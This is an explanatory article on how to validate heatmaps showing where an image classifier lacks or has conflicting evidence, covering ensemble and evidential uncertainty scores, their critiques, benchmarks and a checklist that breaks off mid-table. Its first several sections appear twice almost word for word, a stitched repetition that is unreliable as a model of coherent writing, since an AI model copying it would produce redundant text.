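# Validating maps of where an image classifier lacks evidence or finds it in conflict

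## What an uncertainty map claims and why no correct map exists to compare it with

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns an image one class from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or ship. The network learns to do this from a training set of labeled images. For a new image, it computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score.

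A saliency map is a heatmap of the pixels that matter for the predicted class. On a photo of a dog, it might highlight the muzzle and ears. An uncertainty score is a single number for how uncertain the model is about the whole image. People use it to send doubtful cases to a human or to flag images unlike those in the training set. An uncertainty map assigns each pixel or region a share of, or a role in, that score.

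A saliency map is a poor substitute for an uncertainty map. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* that saliency methods explain one class and assume the prediction is confident. These methods often fail on wrong predictions with large uncertainty, the cases where someone would want an uncertainty map.

A red patch on an uncertainty map is a claim that this part of the image is one reason the uncertainty score is high. Some maps also separate types of uncertainty. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) presents two heatmaps per image, one for regions where the classifier lacks evidence and one for regions where its evidence conflicts. Whether such claims are true depends first on what the underlying scores measure.

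### Noise in the data and ignorance in the model

Researchers most commonly divide uncertainty by whether more data could reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as a photo too blurred for anyone to name the animal in it, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it.

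The standard way to measure both uses an ensemble, which is a group of networks that learned the same task from different random starting points. Member $m$ of the ensemble returns a set of class probabilities $p_m$. Entropy, written $H$, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is zero when one class has all the probability and one bit when two classes share it equally. With $M$ members and an average prediction $\bar{p}$, the decomposition that Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, set out in their survey is

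$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members is the aleatoric part. The remainder $I$, the mutual information between the prediction and the model parameters, is the epistemic part.

If both members of a two-model ensemble predict 50% cat and 50% dog, the total uncertainty is one bit, and all of it is aleatoric. If one member predicts 100% cat and the other 100% dog, the average is still 50–50 and the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic.

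"Epistemic" here means that the members disagree, which isn't quite the same as knowing little. When the members answer 60–40 and 40–60, the epistemic part is only 0.03 bits. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) illustrate the problem with a coin in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*. Suppose one observer considers every possible bias equally likely, while another is sure that the coin always lands on the same side but has no idea which. A traditional Bayesian would call the first observer more ignorant, but the formula gives that observer 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty and the second observer 1 bit.

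An ensemble's epistemic map and a map of missing evidence measure different things, so the first can't serve as the reference for validating the second. Gillis and Trappenberg add that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention, not a property of the data, because the same variability can count as either depending on the type of model and the features it receives.

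### Evidence, vacuity and dissonance

Evidential deep learning does without the ensemble. It trains one network to output an amount of evidence $e_k \geq 0$ for each of $K$ classes. (Whether the trained amounts deserve the name is disputed, and is a matter for the check on the score.) Every class also gets one unit for free, and the sum of everything is the Dirichlet strength $S$. The name comes from the Dirichlet distribution, which in this setting describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. From $S$ follow the belief mass $b_k$, the share of the total opinion committed to class $k$, and the vacuity $u$, the share committed to no class:

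$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k + 1), \qquad b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

The belief masses and the vacuity always add up to 1. With no evidence at all, $S$ equals $K$ and the vacuity is 1.

Dissonance is high when similar amounts of belief support different classes. Hu, Ou and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks*, give the formula in full:

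$$\text{diss} = \sum_i b_i\,\frac{\sum_{j \neq i} b_j\,\text{Bal}(b_j, b_i)}{\sum_{j \neq i} b_j}, \qquad \text{Bal}(b_j, b_i) = 1 - \frac{|b_j - b_i|}{b_j + b_i}$$

The balance function, $\text{Bal}$, compares the beliefs in two classes at a time. According to *Quantifying Classification Uncertainty using Regularized Evidential Neural Networks* (2019), it equals 1 when the two beliefs are equal and 0 when one of them is zero. *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data* (2020) sets dissonance to zero when all beliefs are zero, since there is then nothing to conflict.

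Jeong and colleagues publish an example that makes these formulas concrete. It is a small photo of a cat from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. Their network commits 0.35 of its opinion to cat, 0.37 to dog and nothing to the other eight classes. That leaves a vacuity of 0.28. Since $u = K/S$, the Dirichlet strength is 10/0.28, or about 35.7. Ten of those units are the free ones, so the network found about 25.7 units of evidence, 12.5 for cat and 13.2 for dog. The balance between the two beliefs is 1 − 0.02/0.72, about 0.97, and the dissonance is 0.72 × 0.97, or 0.70. This matches the published figure. (With only two classes in play the formula reduces to twice the smaller belief, which is handy for checking papers.)

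An image that yields one unit of evidence in all has a strength of 11 and a vacuity of 10/11, about 0.91. Even if that unit divides equally between cat and dog, dissonance only reaches 0.09, because it can never exceed the total belief, $1 - u$. Low dissonance can therefore mean either that the evidence agrees or that there is very little of it. Vacuity also depends on the number of classes, so it makes little sense to compare raw vacuity across datasets with different numbers of classes. The cat photo's 25.7 units of evidence would give a vacuity of 0.97 in a classifier with a thousand classes.

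The case for having two scores is that entropy mixes them up. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with three opinions over three classes, which they specify by the Dirichlet parameters $e_k + 1$. Putting these into the formulas gives:

| Dirichlet parameters | Vacuity | Dissonance | Entropy of the expected probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 1, 1) | 0.06 | 0 | 0.27 bits |
| (50, 50, 50) | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.58 bits |
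| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1.58 bits |

A network with a wealth of contradictory evidence and a network with none at all get the same entropy.

Readers can also use the sum rule to catch errors. For a brain scan in an Alzheimer's dataset with four classes, Jeong and colleagues report beliefs of 0.49 and 0.36, zero for the remaining classes, and a vacuity of 0.37. These add up to 1.22, so they can't all describe one opinion. The reported dissonance of 0.71 fits the two beliefs, which suggests that the vacuity is wrong and should be about 0.15. This changes how to interpret the scan, which they present as a case of both conflicting and insufficient evidence.

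Authors also use "vacuity" to mean different things. In *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers*, Sulc (2026) combines the outputs of several evidence heads and moves any mass on which they conflict into the vacuity term. If one head puts 0.9 on cat, another puts 0.9 on dog, and both leave 0.1 uncommitted, the combined vacuity is 0.82, of which 0.81 comes from conflict. Under the definitions above, such conflict raises dissonance without changing vacuity, so a map of Sulc's vacuity would have to pass different tests from a map of Jeong's.

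### Three things a correct map could show

At least three things could count as the correct answer to compare an uncertainty map with: where the image itself is ambiguous or uninformative regardless of the model, which pixels drive this particular model's score, or where people hesitate.

These differ in another photo from Jeong and colleagues, which shows the Statue of Liberty and a parachutist. The photo comes from Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised classes, none of them for statues. The network assigns 0.47 to parachute and 0.33 to church, with a dissonance of 0.65 and a vacuity of 0.21. Jeong and colleagues attribute the church evidence to the statue's vertical structure, which resembles a spire.

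The photo plainly shows a statue, so a map of visual ambiguity would be close to blank. A map of what drives the model's dissonance should highlight both objects, if the paper is right that one provides evidence for the parachute class and the other for the church class. Nobody seems to have collected people's votes on this photo. This is only a guess, but a person given the list of ten classes might pick parachute straight away or get stuck because the list has no word for the statue, and neither reaction is a conflict between parachute and church.

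## What an uncertainty map claims and why no correct map exists to compare it with

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns an image one class from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or ship. The network learns from a training set of labeled images. For a new image, it computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score.

A saliency map is a heatmap of the pixels that matter for the predicted class. In a photo of a dog, it might highlight the muzzle and ears. An uncertainty score is a single number for how uncertain the model is about the whole image. People use it to send doubtful cases to a human or to flag images unlike those in the training set. An uncertainty map combines the two by assigning each pixel or region a share of, or a role in, the uncertainty score.

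A saliency map is a poor substitute for an uncertainty map. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, point out that saliency methods explain one class and assume the prediction is confident. These methods often fail when a prediction is wrong and highly uncertain, which is when someone would want an uncertainty map.

A red patch on an uncertainty map is a claim that this part of the image helps cause the high uncertainty score. Some maps also separate two kinds of uncertainty. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) uses two heatmaps per image, one for regions where the classifier lacks evidence and one for those where its evidence conflicts. Whether such claims are true depends first on what the underlying scores measure.

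### Noise in the data and ignorance in the model

The most common way to divide uncertainty is by whether more data would reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, as when a photo is too blurred for anyone to name the animal in it, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it.

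The standard way to measure both uses an ensemble, which is a group of networks that learned the same task from different random starting points. Member $m$ of the ensemble returns a set of class probabilities $p_m$. Entropy, written $H$, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is zero when one class has all the probability and one bit when two classes share it equally. With $M$ members and an average prediction $\bar{p}$, the decomposition that Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, set out in their survey is

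$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members is the aleatoric part. The remainder $I$, the mutual information between the prediction and the model's parameters, is the epistemic part.

If both members of a two-model ensemble assign 50% to cat and 50% to dog, the total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one member assigns 100% to cat and the other assigns 100% to dog, the average is still 50–50 and the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic.

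"Epistemic" here means that the members disagree, which isn't quite the same as knowing little. When the members answer 60–40 and 40–60, the epistemic part is only 0.03 bits. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann, 2025) illustrates the difference with a coin. One observer considers every possible bias equally likely, while another is sure that the coin always lands on the same side but doesn't know which. On a classical Bayesian view the first observer is more ignorant, but the formula gives that observer 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty and the other 1 bit.

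An ensemble's epistemic map is not a valid reference for a map of missing evidence, because the two measure different things. Gillis and Trappenberg add that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention rather than a property of the data, since the same variability can count as either depending on the type of model and the features it receives.

### Evidence, vacuity and dissonance

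Evidential deep learning does without the ensemble. It trains one network to output an amount of evidence $e_k \geq 0$ for each of $K$ classes. (Critics dispute whether the trained amounts deserve the name, which is a matter for the check on the score.) Every class also gets one unit for free, and the sum of everything is the Dirichlet strength $S$. The name comes from the Dirichlet distribution, which in this setting describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. From $S$ follow the belief mass $b_k$, the share of the total opinion committed to class $k$, and the vacuity $u$, the share committed to no class:

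$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k + 1), \qquad b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

The belief masses and the vacuity always add up to 1. With no evidence at all, $S$ equals $K$ and the vacuity is 1.

Dissonance is high when similar amounts of belief support different classes. Hu, Ou and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks*, give the formula in full:

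$$\text{diss} = \sum_i b_i\,\frac{\sum_{j \neq i} b_j\,\text{Bal}(b_j, b_i)}{\sum_{j \neq i} b_j}, \qquad \text{Bal}(b_j, b_i) = 1 - \frac{|b_j - b_i|}{b_j + b_i}$$

The balance function, $\text{Bal}$, compares two classes at a time. As *Quantifying Classification Uncertainty using Regularized Evidential Neural Networks* (2019) explains, it is 1 when the two beliefs are equal and 0 when one of them is zero. When all beliefs are zero, none can conflict, and *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data* (2020) sets dissonance to zero.

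Jeong and colleagues publish an example that makes the formulas concrete. It is a photo of a cat from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. Their network commits 0.35 of its opinion to cat, 0.37 to dog and nothing to the other eight classes. That leaves a vacuity of 0.28. Since $u = K/S$, the Dirichlet strength is 10/0.28, or about 35.7. Ten of those units are the free ones, so the network found about 25.7 units of evidence, 12.5 for cat and 13.2 for dog. The balance between the two beliefs is 1 − 0.02/0.72, about 0.97, and the dissonance is 0.72 × 0.97, or 0.70. This matches the published figure. (With only two classes in play the formula reduces to twice the smaller belief, which is handy for checking papers.)

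An image that yields only one unit of evidence has a strength of 11 and a vacuity of 10/11, about 0.91. Even if that unit is split equally between cat and dog, dissonance only reaches 0.09, because it can never exceed the total belief, $1 - u$. Low dissonance may therefore mean that the evidence is consistent or that there is hardly any. Vacuity also depends on the number of classes, so comparing raw values across datasets makes little sense. The cat photo's 25.7 units, for example, would give a vacuity of 0.97 in a classifier with a thousand classes.

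The case for having two scores is that entropy mixes them up. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with three opinions over three classes, which they specify by the Dirichlet parameters $e_k + 1$. Putting these into the formulas gives:

| Dirichlet parameters | Vacuity | Dissonance | Entropy of the expected probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 1, 1) | 0.06 | 0 | 0.27 bits |
| (50, 50, 50) | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.58 bits |
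| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1.58 bits |

A network with a wealth of contradictory evidence and a network with none at all get the same entropy.

One can also use the sum rule to find errors. For a brain scan in an Alzheimer's dataset with four classes, Jeong and colleagues report beliefs of 0.49 and 0.36, zero for the other two classes, and a vacuity of 0.37. These add up to 1.22 rather than 1, so they can't all describe one opinion. The reported dissonance of 0.71 fits the two beliefs, which suggests that the vacuity is wrong and should be about 0.15. The lower vacuity would change how one reads the scan, which Jeong and colleagues present as a case of both conflicting and insufficient evidence.

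Authors also differ in what they mean by vacuity. *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (Sulc, 2026) combines the outputs of several evidence heads and moves any mass on which they conflict into the vacuity term. If one head puts 0.9 on cat, another puts 0.9 on dog, and both leave 0.1 uncommitted, the combined vacuity is 0.82, of which 0.81 is conflict. Under the definitions above, an even split between cat and dog counts as dissonance instead, so maps of these two kinds of vacuity would have to pass different tests.

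### Three things a correct map could show

A correct uncertainty map could be defined in at least three ways. It could show where the image itself is ambiguous or uninformative, regardless of the model. It could show which pixels drive a particular model's score. Or it could show where people hesitate.

Another photo from Jeong and colleagues shows that these can differ. The photo, of the Statue of Liberty and a parachutist, comes from Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised classes with no class for statues. The network assigns 0.47 to parachute and 0.33 to church, with a dissonance of 0.65 and a vacuity of 0.21. Jeong and colleagues attribute the evidence for church to the statue's vertical structure, which resembles a spire.

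The statue in this photo is plainly a statue, so a map of visual ambiguity would be nearly blank. A map of what drives the model's dissonance should highlight both objects, if the authors are right that one adds evidence for the parachute class and the other for the church class. People's responses are harder to predict without votes on this photo, but someone given the list of ten classes would plausibly either pick parachute straight away or hesitate over the statue because the list has no word for it. Neither reaction is a conflict between parachute and church. The vacuity of 0.21 is also odd, because it implies about 37.6 units of evidence, well above the cat photo's 25.7, even though the scene contains an object that the network has no class for.

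Larger experiments suggest that such gaps are common. Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of three networks on handwritten digits from 1 to 9, pooled into three classes. In some training sets they added a shortcut by colouring the whole image according to its class or adding a single coloured pixel. They tested every ensemble on the same plain images of zeros, a digit none of them had seen. With strong colour shortcuts in training, the epistemic score was close to its maximum for most of the images they plotted, whereas without shortcuts the scores varied widely. The test images were the same, so their visible ambiguity can't explain the difference.

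Model uncertainty also differs from human disagreement. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, fine-tuned eight networks and compared them with human votes on CIFAR-10H, which adds about 50 votes to each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and on FER+, a set of facial expressions with up to ten votes per face. On 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images and 33.5% of the FER+ images, the annotators disagreed while all eight networks gave the same answer. The CIFAR-10H figure is high partly because one dissenting vote in about 50 counts as disagreement. But the rank correlations between a single model's uncertainty and human disagreement don't depend on that criterion, and they ranged only from 0.24 to 0.55. Sulc found a similar correlation of 0.278 for vacuity on CIFAR-10H.

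None of the three maps can be obtained directly. Mapping ambiguity in the image requires the distribution of correct labels for that exact image, but an ordinary dataset supplies only one label. For human hesitation, the votes in CIFAR-10H and FER+ apply to whole images. Annotators sometimes confuse cats and dogs, for example, but the votes don't show which part of the animal confused them.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) separates two notions of ground truth, what drives the model's score and which features determine the label in the data. It explains why the first is hard to establish for natural images, even though anyone with the network can compute its output for any input. Measuring what a region contributes requires replacing it with something else, and the replacement can add artefacts or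 make the image unlike anything in training. This is especially awkward for an uncertainty score, because an unfamiliar image should raise it.

Even a perfect method of erasing image regions would not give a single correct map. If all the dog evidence in the cat photo comes from the body and all the cat evidence from the face, erasing either region lowers dissonance from 0.70 to zero. Each region then seems to account for the whole score, so their contributions add up to twice the score. One could assign half to each, but nothing in the network makes that division the correct one. Erasing either region also raises vacuity from 0.28 to about 0.44, so the same region can contribute both conflict and evidence.

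### From map to score, and from score to the world

Because there is no correct map to compare with, validation has to rely on the uncertainty score and answer two questions. The first is whether the marked pixels drive the score. This is faithfulness, which *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) describes as how well the map reflects the model's own mechanism for estimating uncertainty. The second is whether the score rises when evidence is missing or in conflict.

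Either link can fail while the other holds. If an ensemble has learned to rely on a colour shortcut, a flawless map would trace its score to how the ensemble responds to the missing colour, and would not show a user whether the digit is hard to read. A heatmap can also highlight the wrong pixels even when the score is sound.

Checking whether the map looks sensible tests neither link. In *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021) show a photo from a dogs-versus-cats task where the map marks a leash and a human hand as sources of uncertainty. They comment that it is easy to see why the model struggles. They made the map by applying plain integrated gradients, a common saliency method, to entropy, and their measurements later in the paper rate that approach as generally poor. If the leash doesn't raise the entropy, the map is wrong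 despite looking convincing. If it does, the map is faithful, even though few people would hesitate between cat and dog because of a leash.

Comparing an uncertainty map with other maps has a similar weakness. Jeong and colleagues note that no existing method produces comparable maps of missing and conflicting evidence, so they use other attribution methods as "validation proxies". Agreement between two maps is encouraging, but methods that start from the same gradients can produce the same errors.

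A validation can also fail if it confuses explaining a model's uncertainty with measuring how uncertain an explanation is. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*, measure the uncertainty of explanations. They draw a saliency map for each of several predictions on the same image and compute the standard deviation at every pixel. The result looks just like an uncertainty map, but a bright pixel means that the saliency maps disagree about its importance. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro state explicitly that this is unrelated to explaining why a prediction is uncertain.

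*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024) uses the variance of an ensemble's outputs as the uncertainty score. If each member's pixel attributions add up to that member's output, this variance equals the sum of all entries in the covariance matrix of those attributions. The diagonal entries give each pixel's variance across members, and the off-diagonal entries give the interactions between pairs of pixels.

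A map that omits the interactions can show uncertainty in a prediction that has none. Suppose one member attributes +1 to one pixel and −1 to another, while a second member does the reverse. Both outputs are zero, so the ensemble's variance is zero. But each pixel's attribution has a variance of 1, so a map of the diagonal alone would mark both pixels as uncertain. The two interaction terms, −1 each, cancel these variances. Schiller and colleagues, who use the diagonal as their uncertainty map, warn that the method also requires attributions that are linear in the prediction, which rules out explainers that rely on random sampling.

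The two links suggest an order for the checks. The uncertainty score comes first, because a faithful map of a meaningless score is useless. The map's formula comes next, because algebra can rule out some claims before anyone runs an experiment. Deletion and insertion tests then check the link from map to score by removing or restoring pixels in the order the map ranks them. Their results depend on what replaces the removed pixels, so that choice needs its own check. Next come planted conflicts, which are contradictions that the tester puts into an image at a known place, and which come closest to providing a known correct answer. Studies of whether the map helps the people who use it follow, and controls come last, to show how much of a good result a worthless map would also have produced.

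## Checking the uncertainty score before checking the map

Suppose a classifier's uncertainty score depended only on the brightness of the image, and rose with it. A perfectly faithful map would mark the bright pixels. It would also do well in a deletion test, because blacking out those pixels would lower the score fastest. But it wouldn't show where evidence is missing or in conflict. Tests of the map can't reveal this problem, so the score first needs its own checks, which don't involve heatmaps.

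A score for missing evidence should fall as the network trains on more relevant data and be higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. If a method has separate scores for missing and conflicting evidence, each should respond to its own cause and not to the other's.

### Adding training data

A tester can train the same network on 10%, 30% and 100% of the training set, keep all other settings fixed, and compare the average uncertainty score on the same held-out images. A score for epistemic uncertainty passes if it falls as the training set grows. In *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating ensembles, epistemic uncertainty fell with more training data on all six datasets in one version of the method and on five of six in another. Aleatoric uncertainty mostly showed no such trend, as it should.

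Evidential deep learning tends to fail this check. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, trace the failure to the training loss. One part of the loss rewards fitting the labels. Another part, the regulariser, penalises evidence, and the developer chooses its weight λ. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best possible evidence for class $k$ on a familiar image $x$, and the resulting vacuity, are

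$$e_k(x) = \frac{\eta_k(x)}{\lambda}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{K + 1/\lambda}$$

where $\eta_k(x)$ is the true probability of class $k$ for that image. These probabilities add up to 1, so the total evidence is always 1/λ. With ten classes, λ = 0.1 gives a vacuity of 0.50 and λ = 0.01 gives 0.09. Even unlimited data leaves vacuity at a level that the developer picked, perhaps without realising it.

Dissonance depends on λ as well. For an image that is truly half cat and half dog, it would be 0.50 with the first setting and 0.91 with the second. (The formula covers several common losses. The original 2018 loss uses squared error, and its target is just as fixed but has no simple formula.)

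Shen and colleagues also trained evidential networks on samples of different sizes. Test accuracy rose with more data, but epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, compared six methods on synthetic two-class data. As the training set grew, uncertainty rose for evidential deep learning but fell or stayed level for the other five methods. They used only three datasets and warn against generalising from them.

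### The collapse to a single point

Dropping the regulariser creates the opposite problem. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, prove that the loss then has a minimum at which the network puts all its weight on a single set of class probabilities. At that minimum, the evidence is infinite and the vacuity is zero, however small the training set.

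Suppose, for example, that 70% of the labels for some kind of image are "cat" and the rest are "dog". A network that puts all its weight on a 70% probability of cat has an average log loss of 0.61. If it instead splits its weight equally between 50% and 90%, its average prediction is still 70%, but its average loss is 0.73. Any spread raises the loss, so training to minimize it discourages the network from reporting uncertainty about its probabilities.

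Jürgens and colleagues then tested this on a one-dimensional problem with two classes. As a reference, they trained an ordinary network on each of 100 fresh training sets and recorded how much the predictions varied. This is a reasonable stand-in for epistemic uncertainty, since it measures how much a prediction depends on the particular training set drawn. They compared this reference with evidential networks at 100, 500 and 1,000 training examples. Without a regulariser, the evidential networks showed almost no uncertainty, and their evidence was still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. With a regulariser, they showed more uncertainty, but it was still far from the reference, especially where there was no training data. Jürgens and colleagues describe the regularisation strength λ as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the whole training set.

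Critics say that the method's uncertainty never vanishes when the classifier is trained with a regulariser, and that it vanishes immediately when the classifier is trained without one. The amount of data doesn't determine the amount of uncertainty in either case.

A vacuity near 1 might also just mean that training got stuck. According to *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025), the gradients of evidential networks vanish where evidence is zero, so the network can't learn from the samples that most need correcting.

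### The defence, and the dispute in 2026

The main defence comes from the critics. Jürgens and colleagues note that many applications only need relative scores. Detecting out-of-distribution images, for example, only requires that unfamiliar images usually score higher than familiar ones. Shen and colleagues likewise conclude that these networks work as detectors of unfamiliar inputs but not as measures of uncertainty.

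Defenders in 2026 mostly accept the mathematics but dispute the interpretation. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, agree that the uncertainty doesn't reach zero with unlimited data, but argue that vacuity measures "distributional uncertainty", the spread of the Dirichlet distribution for one fixed network, rather than doubt about the network's parameters. When evidence is plentiful, that spread is roughly proportional to vacuity. The score therefore has a coherent meaning, but not the one a user would assume on reading that a region "lacks evidence". Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, find a similar collapse in their model of clicks on search results. They cite an earlier defence of evidential deep learning as a useful heuristic rather than an exact measure.

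How good is the heuristic at detecting unfamiliar images? The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, ran a large benchmark of uncertainty methods, and Sulc ran a smaller one:

| Familiar images and source | Evidential network | Plain network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
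| ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues | 0.743 | 0.779 | 0.820 |
| CIFAR-10, Hofman and colleagues | 0.890 | 0.912 | 0.928 |
| CIFAR-10, Sulc | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.954 |

The two CIFAR-10 results for evidential networks are nearly the same, though the sets of unfamiliar images differ. The verdicts differ because of the plain baseline, which Sulc computed from the outputs of an evidential network rather than an ordinary classifier. Applying a different formula to the same outputs raises that baseline from 0.653 to 0.863. In Hofman's CIFAR-10 row, the gap between the evidential and plain networks is within the variation between runs. On ImageNet the gap exceeds that variation, and the evidential network scores worse than the plain one. Ensembles score best in every row, although Grefsrud and colleagues found that none of the deep learning methods they tested, including ensembles, consistently flagged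 unfamiliar inputs.

Active learning is a more direct test of whether a score identifies missing knowledge. The network picks the unlabeled images it is most uncertain about, receives their labels and trains again. On CIFAR-10, Hofman and colleagues report an average accuracy of 0.622 for the evidential network over ten rounds, against 0.794 for a plain network that picked images at random. This is a poor result for a score meant to identify where more data would help, although some of the gap may arise because the evidential network learns less from the same number of images.

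The problem is probably fixable. Shen and colleagues trained several networks on random subsets of the data, then trained one evidential network to reproduce their disagreement. Its epistemic uncertainty behaved properly, but the method requires training the extra networks. *Courtroom Analogy* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) instead combines one Dirichlet opinion per class, and its epistemic uncertainty also falls as CIFAR-10 training data grows. But neither score is the vacuity that published maps of missing evidence use, so these results don't apply to those maps.

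### Training on artificial unfamiliar images

Ordinary training doesn't show a network unfamiliar images, so some developers create artificial ones. Jeong and colleagues added about three artificial images for every ten real ones in each training batch. They made these from random noise or by altering real images (shuffling pixels, inverting brightness and rotating). They gave each artificial image a uniform label, which assigns the same probability to every class, and described this as "maximum uncertainty".

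This training uses examples to teach the network that static, scrambled texture and odd brightness should get little evidence. None of the examples shows an intact object from a class the network doesn't know, which may be part of the reason the Statue of Liberty photo had a vacuity of only 0.21. A vacuity map from such a network could be faithful and still mostly mark regions that resemble the developer's artificial images.

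A uniform label is also ambiguous, because it fits both zero evidence for every class and a large, equal amount of evidence for each. If artificial images go through the same loss as real ones, the formula from Shen and colleagues favours the second. With ten classes and λ = 0.01, the target would be a vacuity of 0.09 and a dissonance of 0.91, so the classifier would be trained to show conflicting evidence rather than a lack of it. To train it to show a lack of evidence, the loss has to push evidence toward zero on these images, as some methods do, which is worth checking when judging a map.

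Jeong and colleagues' own check on unfamiliar images is to rotate a handwritten 9 from 0° to 180°. They report high vacuity throughout, and take this as validation. It's weak evidence, because random rotations were among the images that they had trained the network to find uncertain. High vacuity "throughout" also seems to include the upright 9, an ordinary digit that should score low. And an upside-down 9 looks much like a 6, so a good score might well fall again near 180°. (Training on rotated digits may have caused the trouble at both ends, since a rotated 6 with a uniform label looks like a 9.)

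A fairer check leaves one class, say ships, out of training and then tests whether ships get higher uncertainty scores than held-out images of the other classes. Even training on real unfamiliar images doesn't guarantee success. Shen and colleagues found that a method that does this had no clear advantage over a similar one that doesn't.

### Separating missing from conflicting evidence

*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) tests whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty scores are separate by replacing between 10% and 50% of the training labels with random ones and leaving the images unchanged. This should raise aleatoric uncertainty but not epistemic uncertainty. The test divides the percentage rise in epistemic uncertainty by the percentage rise in aleatoric uncertainty, and a ratio above 0.3 counts as substantial contamination. For example, if aleatoric uncertainty rises by 50% and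 epistemic by 20%, the ratio is 0.4 and the scores fail.

The same idea works for dissonance and vacuity, though absolute changes are safer than percentages when dissonance starts near zero. But an evidential network can pass this test for a bad reason. With ten classes, λ = 0.01 and one clear label per image, the formulas give a dissonance of zero and a vacuity of 0.09. Randomly replacing half the labels raises dissonance to about 0.30 and leaves vacuity at exactly 0.09. Vacuity would have stayed at 0.09 whatever happened to the labels, so this apparently perfect separation doesn't show that vacuity measures a lack of evidence.

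The separation test therefore needs a second part in which vacuity should change. Removing most of one class's training images should raise vacuity for that class. Dissonance may also rise a little if the network starts to confuse the class with similar ones, but vacuity should account for most of the change.

### Comparing vacuity with annotator disagreement

Another test of a score is whether it is high for images on which people disagree. Sulc ran this test on the 10,000 CIFAR-10H images, using a network that had never seen people's votes, and found a rank correlation of 0.278. Sulc also ran it on 1,514 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, where about 100 people per pair judged how one sentence bears on the other, and found a correlation of 0.346.

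These correlations are real but weak. Each ranking accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other for images and 12% for language (the squared correlations). The relationship looks stronger in averages, with mean vacuity rising steadily across five groups of images, from 0.008 where people agreed most to 0.043 where they agreed least. But even in the last group, the network assigned an average of more than 95% of its opinion to specific classes. All of these figures come from a single training run.

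The result also isn't specific to vacuity. On the sentence pairs, the entropy of ordinary softmax probabilities reached 0.390, slightly more than vacuity. Sulc acknowledges this and argues that vacuity's advantage is in its interpretation. But entropy doesn't separate missing evidence from conflicting evidence, so a test on which entropy does as well as vacuity can't show that vacuity separates them.

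Annotator disagreement is arguably the wrong test for a measure of missing evidence. Hofman and colleagues treat the votes as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, because they reflect ambiguity that more training images wouldn't remove. On that view, the votes are a better test of dissonance. Sulc's vacuity includes conflict between the network's evidence heads, which Sulc considers the main reason it differs between images. The correlation therefore suggests that the network's conflicts loosely follow human ones, but it is only weak evidence about whether the network can detect when it lacks evidence.

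### When to go on to the map

The following thresholds are judgment calls, except for the 0.3, but a tester should set a rule like this before looking at any heatmaps. Each check needs several training runs because evidential scores can vary a lot between runs.

| Check | Pass | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images, of a kind absent from training | AUROC at least matches a plain network's and is clearly above 0.5 | Stop: the score adds nothing worth mapping |
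| More training data, with λ fixed | The missing-evidence score falls in every run | Continue, but drop any claim that more data would help in the marked regions |
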